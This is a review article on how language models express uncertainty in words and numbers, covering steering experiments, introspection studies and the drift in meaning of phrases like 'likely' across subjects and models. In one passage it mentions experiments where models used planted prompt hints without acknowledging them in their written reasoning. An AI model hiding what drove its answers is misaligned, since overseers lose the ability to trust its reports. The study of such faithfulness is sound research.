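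Wang and Zhang evaluated 24 methods, covering both numbers and hedging phrases. They link good results on open-ended questions to comparing several candidate answers, combining repeated samples and using more than one signal. A method can do any of these with either format. In earlier arithmetic experiments with GPT-3, Lin and colleagues also found no consistent winner between words and numbers.

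For people, the better format depends on who is communicating. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which speakers tended to prefer words, while listeners tended to prefer numbers. Speakers lean towards numbers in medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can have serious consequences. But a number can suggest more precision than the speaker has, and people with weak numeracy may misread it.

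The table compares the tests covered here.

| Study | Models | What differed | Result | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, fine-tuning only | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Four phrases or two decimals in the prompt | Phrases ahead by 2.1 and 6.2 points in precision on familiar sets; mixed for Mistral on WebQuestions | One run each; number of categories, ease of prediction and possibly headings and settings also differed |
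| Dong and colleagues, full methods with retrieval | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Phrases or decimals, and the reward | FAITH ahead by 3.1 and 1.7 points in precision on familiar sets | UAlign's scores before retrieval copied from a system with ten samples instead of six; known questions apparently counted differently |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 13B | Percentage or phrase before the answer | Honesty about equal; accuracy 2.5 to 3.5 points higher with phrases; more unknowable questions refused with percentages | Length and number of prefixes; accuracy of the stated confidence not scored |
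| Ulmer and colleagues | Six commercial models | Numbers or words, as the model chose | Both varied widely with the situation | Different metrics and possibly different selections of answers |
| Wang and Zhang | Four models | 24 methods, some using numbers and some using words | No method consistently best | Methods also differed in sampling, reasoning and conversion of phrases |

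## Does stated confidence come from the model's internal state?

Suppose a model writes "It's probably Canberra". The hedge may reflect the model's own uncertainty, if its probability is split between Canberra and Sydney and something in the network detects the split and turns it into "probably". Or the model may have learned that people often get this capital wrong and hedge when they discuss it, in which case it would write "probably" regardless of how much its own answers varied when it was asked repeatedly. The wording is the same in both cases, and the calibration may be similar too, because questions that people find hard are often hard for models.

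A real model could do some of each. The two explanations predict different results in these tests:

| Test | If the model reads its own state | If the model imitates hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Compare its hedges with its own repeated answers | It hedges where the answers vary | It hedges on questions that sound hard, even if its answers agree |
| Change its uncertainty but not the question | The hedges change too | The hedges stay the same |
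| Train a second model to predict its behaviour | It predicts itself better than the second model does | The second model predicts it equally well |

### Do hedges follow the model's own answers?

Yona and colleagues (2024) made the first comparison, using five models from Google and OpenAI. They took questions from Natural Questions and from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and things. When the models answered normally, they never hedged, although their average intrinsic confidence on PopQA was at most about 0.8. The team then told the models to hedge when uncertain, with or without four worked examples. The table shows the four larger models' faithfulness scores on PopQA, averaged over bands of intrinsic confidence.

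| Model | No instruction | Instruction to hedge | Instruction with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On Natural Questions, no score was above 0.59. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, so Gemini Ultra's 0.70 looks like real progress. But a model can also reach 0.70 without any access to its own uncertainty. Suppose it hedges every answer in the same way, with decisiveness *d*. Averaged evenly over all levels of intrinsic confidence *v*, its score is

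$$1-\int_0^1 |d-v|\,dv = \tfrac{1}{2} + d(1-d)$$

This is 0.5 when *d* is 1, but 0.75 when *d* is 0.5. A model that called every answer a coin toss would therefore score higher than every result in the table, and one that always wrote "probably", with a decisiveness of 0.72, would match Gemini Ultra. The 2024 paper gives 0.5 as the baseline for decisiveness that ignores confidence, which is correct for a model that is always certain but too low for one that always hedges. The same objection applies to the averages of up to 0.62 that *MetaFaith* later reported with simple instructions.

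Hedging every answer equally produces no correlation between a model's decisiveness and its confidence. For two of the best combinations of model and prompt, Yona and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two. The models often hedged when their repeated answers agreed and sounded certain when they didn't. They therefore seem more likely to have been imitating hedged language than reporting their internal state, at least when they had only been prompted to hedge.

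### The argument that models could do better

In their 2026 position paper, Yona and colleagues put current models at 0.5 to 0.7 on this score and argue that the gap can be closed. To word an answer faithfully, a model only has to detect its own confidence, say 0.6, and choose a matching hedge. It doesn't have to tell truth from error. Both the confidence and the wording belong to the model, so developers can check whether they match without knowing the right answer.

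They also think that faithful hedging would make models more useful. If a model has a well-calibrated confidence of 60% in each of a group of answers, it can avoid errors only by withholding the whole group, including the 60% that are right. If it hedges, it can give all of them, and the user knows that "I'm not certain" means the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. A system that can search the web could use the same signal to decide when to search and how far to trust a result that contradicts the model's memory.

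Researchers can estimate a model's intrinsic confidence from repeated samples, but this doesn't show that the model can use that confidence when it writes a single reply, since it doesn't have access to the other samples. The network might still represent the spread of its possible answers before it writes one. Yona and colleagues cite interpretability research and the better stated confidence of reasoning models as signs that it does.

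They list several unsolved problems besides outdated training data and the overconfidence that further training can cause. A good hedge depends on the source of the doubt, since "it depends what you mean" and "I don't remember" call for different responses from the user. Tests of search systems usually score only the final answer, so a model loses no points for looking up what it already knew.

The most serious problem is that a model may learn a rule such as "hedge when the question mentions something rare" instead of using its internal state. Liu and colleagues reward a model when its stated confidence agrees with the confidence estimated from its sampled answers, but this doesn't rule out the problem. A model that had learned which kinds of question tend to produce varied answers would get much of the reward without using its internal state on any particular question. Yona and colleagues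 therefore call for causal tests, which change something inside the model and observe the effect.

### A direction for sounding unsure

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the part of the network that controls hedging. They told models to express uncertainty, had a larger model rate how doubtful each answer sounded, and picked the questions with the most and least hedged answers. At each layer, they recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the answer began, and subtracted the average for the confidently answered questions from the average for the hedged ones. The result is a *direction*, a list of numbers they can add to or subtract from the activations.

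The two groups of questions formed separate clusters from the middle layers onwards. Directions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA were very similar, and the TriviaQA direction also worked on the other two sets. Adding it made answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them less hedged. A model's wording can therefore change while its knowledge stays the same, so a hedge alone doesn't prove that the model's answers vary.

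Verbal uncertainty had only a moderate correlation with semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. Part of the weakness comes from how semantic entropy treats refusals. If a model says "I don't know" in every sample, the wording is as doubtful as possible, but the entropy is zero because the samples agree. Llama refused 43% of PopQA questions. But Mistral 7B refused only 6% of NQ-Open questions and still had a correlation of 0.24, so refusals can't fully explain the weak correlations.

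The mismatch is useful for finding errors, since a wrong answer often combines high entropy with confident wording. Ji and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to both measurements to predict which answers were hallucinations. Its AUROC was higher than that of semantic entropy alone for all three small models on all three question sets, by 5.5 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 0.5 points for Llama on TriviaQA to 22 for Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA. The largest gain may come partly from the scoring, which counts refusals as non-hallucinations. Qwen refused 37% of PopQA questions, and refusals are easy to identify by their doubtful wording.

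Then, while the model answered, they added the direction whenever their detector predicted a hallucination. The strength they used was the gap between the rescaled semantic entropy and the verbal uncertainty, up to a maximum. The table gives averages over the three question sets before and after this intervention. The last three columns are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Correlation of wording and entropy | Confident wrong answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
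|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 → 0.55 | 32.4 → 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 → 0.60 | 46.9 → 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 → 0.39 | 48.1 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 → 0.76 | 29.7 → 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% in relative terms, and the models lost few correct answers. A little over half of the reduction came from models refusing instead of answering wrongly, and the rest came from models hedging their wrong answers.

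As a control, the team added random vectors of the same size to Llama 8B's activations. On TriviaQA, they produced about three-quarters of the real direction's reduction (from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0%). The figures were 36% and 40% on the other two datasets. Much of the small benefit on TriviaQA seems to come from disturbing the model at the right moment, while the direction itself matters on harder questions.

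These results show that a model's wording can follow its uncertainty when an outside program measures that uncertainty and adjusts the model accordingly. Without this adjustment, the smaller models' wording matched their uncertainty only loosely. The 70-billion-parameter model's wording matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.60.

### Does confidence affect what a model does?

A model could also act on its uncertainty without describing it well. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether confidence determines when a model declines to answer in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. The models first had to answer every question, and the team used the probability of the chosen option, corrected for calibration, as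 the model's confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. A rise of 0.1 in its earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The researchers also tried to predict abstention from the question's difficulty, how easily a search could find relevant information, and a numerical summary of the question's content and style. When they analyzed all these factors together, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of the others.

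That comparison helps test for imitation. If GPT-4o had abstained because questions sounded obscure, their content should have predicted its abstentions, and it mostly didn't. However, the summary of that content had only ten components, so it could have missed cues that a large network would use. Confidence alone also explained only about a tenth of the variation in abstention, by an approximate measure.

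To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues adjusted Gemma's activations. They took 25 correctly answered questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, which they added or subtracted on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed furthest toward low confidence and 7.0% when pushed furthest toward high confidence, compared with 28.2% without any adjustment. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

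This evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when "abstain" had the highest probability. The team built their direction from the gap between the best answer and "abstain", which is nearly the same thing as the decision. Steering the model along that direction would probably change how often it abstained, whether the direction represented confidence or just a tendency to choose option 5. For the same reason, a drop in the probability of "abstain" is hardly a separate cause of abstaining less. The stronger evidence that confidence plays a role is that measurements taken before "abstain" was an option predicted later choices.

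In another test, the models received instructions to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, such as 70%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

### Do words and numbers use the same signal?

Kumaran and colleagues also had each model rate its own answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the calibrated probabilities did, and the correlation between ratings and probabilities was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet the ratings helped to predict abstention in all four models even after controlling for the probabilities, so a model's stated confidence is related to its behavior in a way that its answer probabilities don't fully capture.

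Probes on Gemma's activations suggest that the phrases and probabilities it uses to state its confidence have a partly shared source. Activations from just before the answer predicted 39% of the variation in the phrases and 58% of the variation in the probabilities. Most of this information was separate, since the activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variation in the phrases than the probabilities did, and 45 points more of the variation in the probabilities than the phrases did. The same activations contained little information about whether the answer was right, separating right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59).

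Researchers computed the probabilities in that comparison. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, instead compared hedges with numbers that the model states. They gave Qwen3-4B 450 short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The model should say that the pencil "might" be in the blue box. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should say that the pencil "is" in the blue one.

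Qwen3-4B also had to express its uncertainty by saying "I don't know" or by giving a score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). In the 300 uncertain stories, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time with words, 27% with refusals and 80% with scores. It gave a score of 5 to nearly everything. The wording of the task may be partly responsible, since a model that is sure the story leaves the answer open might reasonably say it is certain.

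The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible, using *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation down into many features, most of which are inactive at any one time. From the features that were more active in uncertain stories, they picked the 20 that pushed the model most strongly towards "might" or "could". Suppressing these features in stories the model had got right reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model expresses certainty by default and that a small group of features overrides this when there is reason for doubt, so the model sounds sure if those features are too weak.

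Amplifying the same 20 features had very different effects on the three ways of expressing doubt:

| Format | Wrongly certain answers tested | Corrected by amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Hedges and refusals therefore share part of their mechanism, and stated scores seem nearly disconnected from it. But the model gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 when it was wrong, and the expected score drifted down as amplification increased. So the score may draw on the same features rather than a separate source, but too weakly to overcome the model's strong tendency to write "5".

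The two studies suggest that a model's words and numbers draw on overlapping information but weight it differently, so a developer can't assume that a hedge and a percentage express the same internal quantity. The second study tested one small model with its reasoning mode switched off. Its stories contain all the evidence the model needs, so the study shows how the model expresses doubt that comes from a text. The model may express doubt about its own memory differently.

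### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

If a model has access to its own state, it should be able to report facts about itself that an observer can't learn from its behaviour. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for it in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned a model on 30,000 examples to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts. For instance, the model might have to predict the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have continued with "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one and tested both on new kinds of task.

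| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap: GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its own answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. The self-trained models' predictions also seemed to reflect how likely their answers were, even though the training data contained only the most likely one. In one test, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities was 8.7 points after training on itself, compared with 21.3 for the other model.

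The ability was narrow. Models couldn't predict the length of their replies or the main character of a story they would write, perhaps because a long reply is too much to simulate in one step. They had no advantage in predicting whether a user's question would make them change their answer. On that task, GPT-4o predicted Llama slightly better than Llama predicted itself (76.5% against 74.5%). The training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

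In a later study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) offer a simpler explanation for such an advantage. A model may predict itself better than other models can just because it is more similar to itself than they are. The study controlled for this with 21 open models, some of them almost identical, such as copies trained from different random starting points. Song and colleagues measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability in pairs where only one was grammatical, and also asked each model which sentence was better English.

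A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from how closely they matched a very similar model's, which suggests that models don't consult their own probabilities when they answer. The match depended only on how similar the two models were. An experiment on predicting words had the same result. The models understood the questions well enough to score above chance, but their replies agreed only weakly with their own probabilities, so asking a model and measuring its probabilities seem to draw on different knowledge.

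The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behaviour and found little ability to do so before that training, whereas the grammar study used no such training. One of Binder and colleagues' experiments also resembles a comparison of twins. They took a GPT-4o that could predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it to behave differently, without any examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had shifted towards the new behaviour, as they should if the model was simulating its own answer.

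Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same or less computation. They compare reports that meet only weaker definitions to that of a patient who reads a thermometer and announces a fever. The patient's report is correct and has the right cause, but anyone could have read the thermometer.

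In their experiment, four models from OpenAI and Google were asked to write a sentence and say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. Their self-reports were plausible but clearly inferred from the text. The result is weaker evidence about reports of uncertainty, because the software applies the temperature setting after the network has computed its probabilities. The network may contain no information about temperature for the model to read, whereas its uncertainty about Canberra is in those probabilities.

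*Concept injection* tests introspection by adding the activation pattern for some concept to the network and checking whether the model reports it. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used this method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He also takes a middle position on the earlier disagreement. He accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and thinks this is because each has access to its own learned concepts. But he doesn't think the self-prediction experiments show that a model is aware of how it is processing a question. On this reading, a model could say "I'd answer Canberra" by running the same computation that produces the answer, without monitoring that computation.

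For stated confidence, even this weaker ability would be useful if the simulation included the alternatives and their probabilities. The results on Llama's calibration suggest that it can include them for short answers, after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It also describes experiments in which models used hints planted in the prompt but usually didn't acknowledge them in their written reasoning, so a longer self-report isn't necessarily more accurate.

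### An estimator that sees only the question

FAITH's estimator predicts a description of the answering model before that model produces any output. Its labels could reflect the particular model, or only how hard the question is.

High accuracy doesn't show that stated confidence comes from the model's internal state, because an estimator could achieve it by learning only how difficult questions are. If Llama and Mistral both know the answers to most easy questions and neither knows the answers to most hard ones, such an estimator would do well on both models. Questions that only one of the models can answer are more informative. On these questions, an estimator that predicts the same label for both models is right about exactly one of them, so its average accuracy is 50%.

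Doing better than 50% would show that the estimator has learned something about the particular model, but it could have learned this from the training labels, for example that Llama is weak on sport. To test for privileged access, researchers would train an estimator built from Llama and one built from Mistral on the same Llama labels, then repeat the experiment with Mistral's labels. If each estimator did better than the other on its own model's labels, it would be using information that the labels alone don't provide. The grammar study is a reason to also test an estimator built from a near twin of each model, since an estimator may do well only because it resembles the model it describes.

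Binder and colleagues regard earlier work on whether models "know what they know" as a version of their own test. They describe the results of Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of this kind, which used models at the level of GPT-3, as mixed but generally positive. Success on questions very different from those in training would be further evidence that stated confidence comes from the model's internal state, since cues about difficulty are unlikely to carry over.

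Studies of activations have reached different conclusions about how much a model's state reveals at the end of a question. Ji and colleagues trained probes to predict both kinds of uncertainty at that point, without sampling. For Llama 8B, the predicted values detected hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.735 on TriviaQA, 0.572 on NQ-Open and 0.748 on PopQA, compared with 0.797, 0.660 and 0.757 for measured values. Using predicted values to adjust the wording also reduced confident errors, but by less than using measured values. On PopQA, for example, these errors fell from 33.7% to 29.7% with predicted values and to 21.6% with measured values.

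In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, activations at the end of the question predicted almost nothing about Gemma's confidence. They became predictive only after the model had processed the answer options. The difference probably comes from the multiple-choice format. Confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options are, which can't be known from the question alone. FAITH's questions are open-ended, so Ji and colleagues' result is the closer parallel.

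A probe reads the activations of the model that will answer, while FAITH's estimator is a separate model that reads text. The estimator is therefore an outsider by Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition, and its labels can't count as introspection even when they are right. Dong and colleagues sampled answers to the same training questions from both Llama and Mistral, so they already have most of the data they need to find out which kind of information their labels contain.

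## Do confidence phrases keep a stable meaning?

"It's likely Canberra" is informative only if the model's "likely" answers are right at a fairly steady rate. A model's "likely" answers may be right more often in biology than in history. Two models may use the word for different degrees of confidence. A model may also use it consistently for answers that are right 95% of the time, while its readers take it to mean about 70%.

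### What a reader gets wrong

Suppose a model's "likely" answers are right 90% of the time in biology and 60% of the time in history. A reader who has checked many of the biology answers will take "likely" to mean about 90%. Among 100 "likely" history answers, this reader will expect about 10 to be wrong, but about 40 will be.

The mistake also leads to bad decisions. If checking an answer takes one minute and relying on a wrong one wastes five, an unchecked biology answer wastes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 minutes on average, so checking isn't worth it. An unchecked history answer wastes 0.4 × 5 = 2 minutes. A reader who doesn't check history answers either loses 200 minutes over 100 of them, when checking them all would have taken 100.

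A test with equal numbers of "likely" answers from both subjects would hide the problem. The phrase would be right 75% of the time overall, so a reader who assumed 75% would be well calibrated on average, but would underestimate accuracy by 15 percentage points in biology and overestimate it by 15 in history.

The same drift can happen when the model writes "90%" instead of "likely". Jenane and colleagues' Brier-trained probabilities, for example, had about twice as much calibration error on mathematics as on trivia and search questions. But because "90%" states a rate, a reader can show that it is wrong for history questions by checking some of the answers. To check "likely", the reader first has to decide what rate to expect.

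### One model, different subjects

Linguists call words and phrases such as "likely" and "I think" *epistemic markers*. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines the confidence of a marker *W*, for a model *M* on a dataset *D*, as

$$\mathrm{Conf}(W, D, M) = \frac{1}{|Q_W|}\sum_{q \in Q_W} \mathbb{I}\bigl(M(q)\text{ is correct}\bigr)$$

where *Q*<sub>W</sub> is the set of questions whose answers contain the marker. This is the accuracy of those answers, so "likely" would have a confidence of 0.9 in biology and 0.6 in history.

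Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use the model's intrinsic confidence instead of accuracy. They point out that a model could use "perhaps" quite differently from people and still be informative, if it always used the word at the same level of confidence. They estimate intrinsic confidence from 20 samples and define a marker's value as the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "likely" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the value is 0.7.

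They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They kept markers that appeared at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too. To measure stability, they compared each marker's value with the model's confidence in new sentences containing that marker. When the new sentences came from the same dataset, the models' average errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, with a mean of 0.12. When they came from a different dataset, the errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.29, with a mean of 0.20. GPT-5's error rose the most, from 0.11 to 0.26. Even a stable marker will produce some error, because confidence varies from sentence to sentence, so the increase between datasets measures drift better than the error itself.

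The table shows some of the values for Qwen3-32B. The task in HaluEval is to spot hallucinations in other answers.

| Phrase | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

For this model, the subject is a better guide to confidence than the phrase. "Possibly" on SciQ's science questions goes with much higher confidence than "probably" on SimpleQA's hard factual questions. The average values of "probably" and "possibly" across all 11 datasets differ by only 0.15, while the value of "probably" alone varies by 0.38 between datasets.

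This could happen even if the model always follows the same rule for using a word. Suppose it writes "likely" whenever its confidence is above 0.5. On hard questions, most of those answers will have a confidence near 0.6, and on easy ones near 0.95, so the average depends on how hard the questions are. The results fit this explanation, since markers' values tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with a correlation above 0.6 for seven of the 13 models.

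The prompt may also have exaggerated the drift. It required "only your hedged answer", so the models hedged even when their confidence was high. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, although its sampled answers all agreed. Without that instruction, the model might have stated such facts plainly, which would have lowered the value of "likely" on easy subjects.

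A reader could still manage if the phrases kept the same order, from least to most confident, across datasets. For most models, the contrast between hedging and not hedging is fairly stable, but the order of the hedges is not. With unhedged sentences included, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Gemini 3 Flash. Without them, it fell to 0.27, 0.33 and 0.03. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, at 0.80 without the unhedged sentences. Even the contrast between hedging and not hedging does not always hold. On SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had a lower average confidence (0.74) than those with "most likely" (0.81).

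Liu and Cohan report that larger models are more stable. This holds within the Qwen and Llama families, but GPT-5's error across datasets was no better than GPT-5 Nano's and worse than GPT-5 Mini's. They also tested four models with a prompt, adapted from *MetaFaith*, that tells the model it has excellent self-awareness. The error across datasets stayed the same or rose slightly, and the markers' values moved closer together.

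### Different models

On PopQA, "likely" has a value of 0.63 for Qwen3-32B and 0.81 for GPT-5. Someone who switched between these models would have to relearn what the word means, even for the same kind of question.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how models interpret confidence phrases rather than how they use them. They asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They disagreed most about "possible". Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models.

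In a second test, each model had to choose a phrase for a given number and then, in a separate query, give a number for that phrase. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

| Model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

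Large models can therefore translate between words and numbers fairly well, while some small ones do worse than if they always gave the same answer. Dong and colleagues tested FAITH on models from the same two families as those in the last two rows. The small models' poor results make it less plausible that such models already have a precise sense of what confidence phrases mean. They don't show that FAITH fails, because its training teaches a model what its labels predict.

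### Models and human readers

In the earliest of these comparisons, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker, here Maria, thought the claim was. They tested 14 expressions and scored each response by the share of people who had given the same number. Seven of the models agreed with the group more than the average person did. GPT-4o's average response to an expression differed from the group's by 5.6 points, compared with 8.9 for individual people and 21.4 for the small model OLMo 7B.

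The models did worse when they could tell whether the statement was true. They tended to rate a speaker as more certain of a true statement than of a false one, even when the speaker used the same expression. The difference was 49.5 points for "possible", but for "uncertain" it averaged 5.7, and most models were close to that. People showed a much smaller bias. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that each called a finding "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity causes climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. These headlines misreport how sure the speakers were, though the changes may be sensible editing.

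Petridis and colleagues presented the words without the statements. The models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The human figure comes from a 1990 review of 20 studies, in which people split between readings near zero and near 50, so the average describes few of them well. The models also rated the other expressions between the three fixed points somewhat higher than people did. People's values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to almost 96, so the models were about 5 points higher per word on average.

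A gap of 5 points is small, but it concerns words that a model reads. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, examined the words that models write. They compiled human values for 115 expressions from earlier studies, then fitted a separate set of values to a model's own answers, so that expressions common in correct answers scored high and those common in wrong answers scored low. These are the largest gaps in their comparison for GPT-4o on SciQ:

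| Phrase | People | GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 | −0.655 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 | −0.498 |
| Reasonable to assume | 0.605 | 0.355 | −0.250 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 | −0.243 |
| Can | 0.570 | 0.355 | −0.215 |
| Think | 0.490 | 0.645 | +0.155 |

The sizes of these gaps are doubtful because the GPT-4o scores look like positions on a rescaled range, not probabilities. All the GPT-4o scores in the comparison are multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. If they were probabilities, the first row would mean that GPT-4o is always wrong when it writes "likely", which is hard to believe. The order of the phrases is more informative. People take "very likely" to express much more confidence than "I think", but in GPT-4o's answers "I think" scored 0.710, twice as high as "very likely".

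The fitting method may have distorted the order too. It pulls the scores of similar phrases together, measuring similarity by shared sequences of three units, apparently letters. By that measure, "likely" and "unlikely" are very similar, since they share four of six sequences. The pull is weak, but it could matter for phrases with few examples.

Duan and colleagues also report results that don't depend on individual scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the human values gave GPT-4o's phrases an AUROC of 0.41. This is worse than chance, so a reader who took the phrases at face value would have trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The fitted values raised the AUROC to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model's SciQ answers and applied to another's gave an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72, so models do use the phrases in somewhat similar ways.

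GPT-4o interpreted these expressions much as people do in one study but used them differently in another. A model can interpret "very likely" the way people usually mean it and still use it for answers that are not very likely to be right.

### Possible remedies

A developer could restrict the model to a short list of phrases with stated ranges, for example "likely" for 70–90%. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the meaning of "likely" could then vary by at most 20 percentage points, and a history answer with a 60% chance of being right would need a different phrase. Petridis and colleagues mention that medicine and intelligence work have standardised scales of this kind, based on "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". "Possible" looks like a poor choice because readers disagree so much about what it means.

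A fixed list of confidence phrases loses detail, since answers with estimated probabilities of 71% and 89% get the same word, and it makes the writing more repetitive. Readers also have to know the definitions. More importantly, the list can't correct a wrong estimate. If a model wrongly estimated that its history answers had an 85% chance of being correct, it would still call them "likely".

Writing "likely (75%)" removes most of the ambiguity for the reader and makes different models' phrases comparable. It sounds less natural, though, and the number may suggest more precision than the model has. The word and the number could also conflict, as when Qwen3-4B used hedging words correctly in many of the logic stories where its scores indicated certainty. And the number's meaning can shift between subjects, like the word's.

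Developers can address that drift by checking a sample of answers in each subject and correcting the phrase values for that subject. Duan and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with isotonic regression on mathematics problems (GSM8K), a harder set (GSM-Hard) and medical exam questions (MedQA). The table shows the calibration error before and after recalibration, for the fitted phrase values and for a numerical score based on token probabilities.

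| Source of the score | GSM-Hard | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases | 0.221 → 0.054 | 0.046 → 0.005 | 0.127 → 0.026 |
| Token probabilities | 0.073 → 0.035 | 0.148 → 0.030 | 0.152 → 0.054 |

Both kinds of score had errors that varied between datasets, and both improved a great deal after correction. But calibration doesn't measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so the corrected scores may still do this poorly.

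Recalibrating confidence phrases requires checked answers. If answers given with a phrase are right 60% of the time, an estimate of that rate from ten answers has a standard error of about 15 points, and one from 100 answers has a standard error of about 5. At 100 answers per phrase in each subject, five phrases in 11 subjects would need 5,500 checked answers, and developers would have to repeat the work whenever the model changed. The system also has to recognise which subject a question belongs to, and it has no correction for a new subject.

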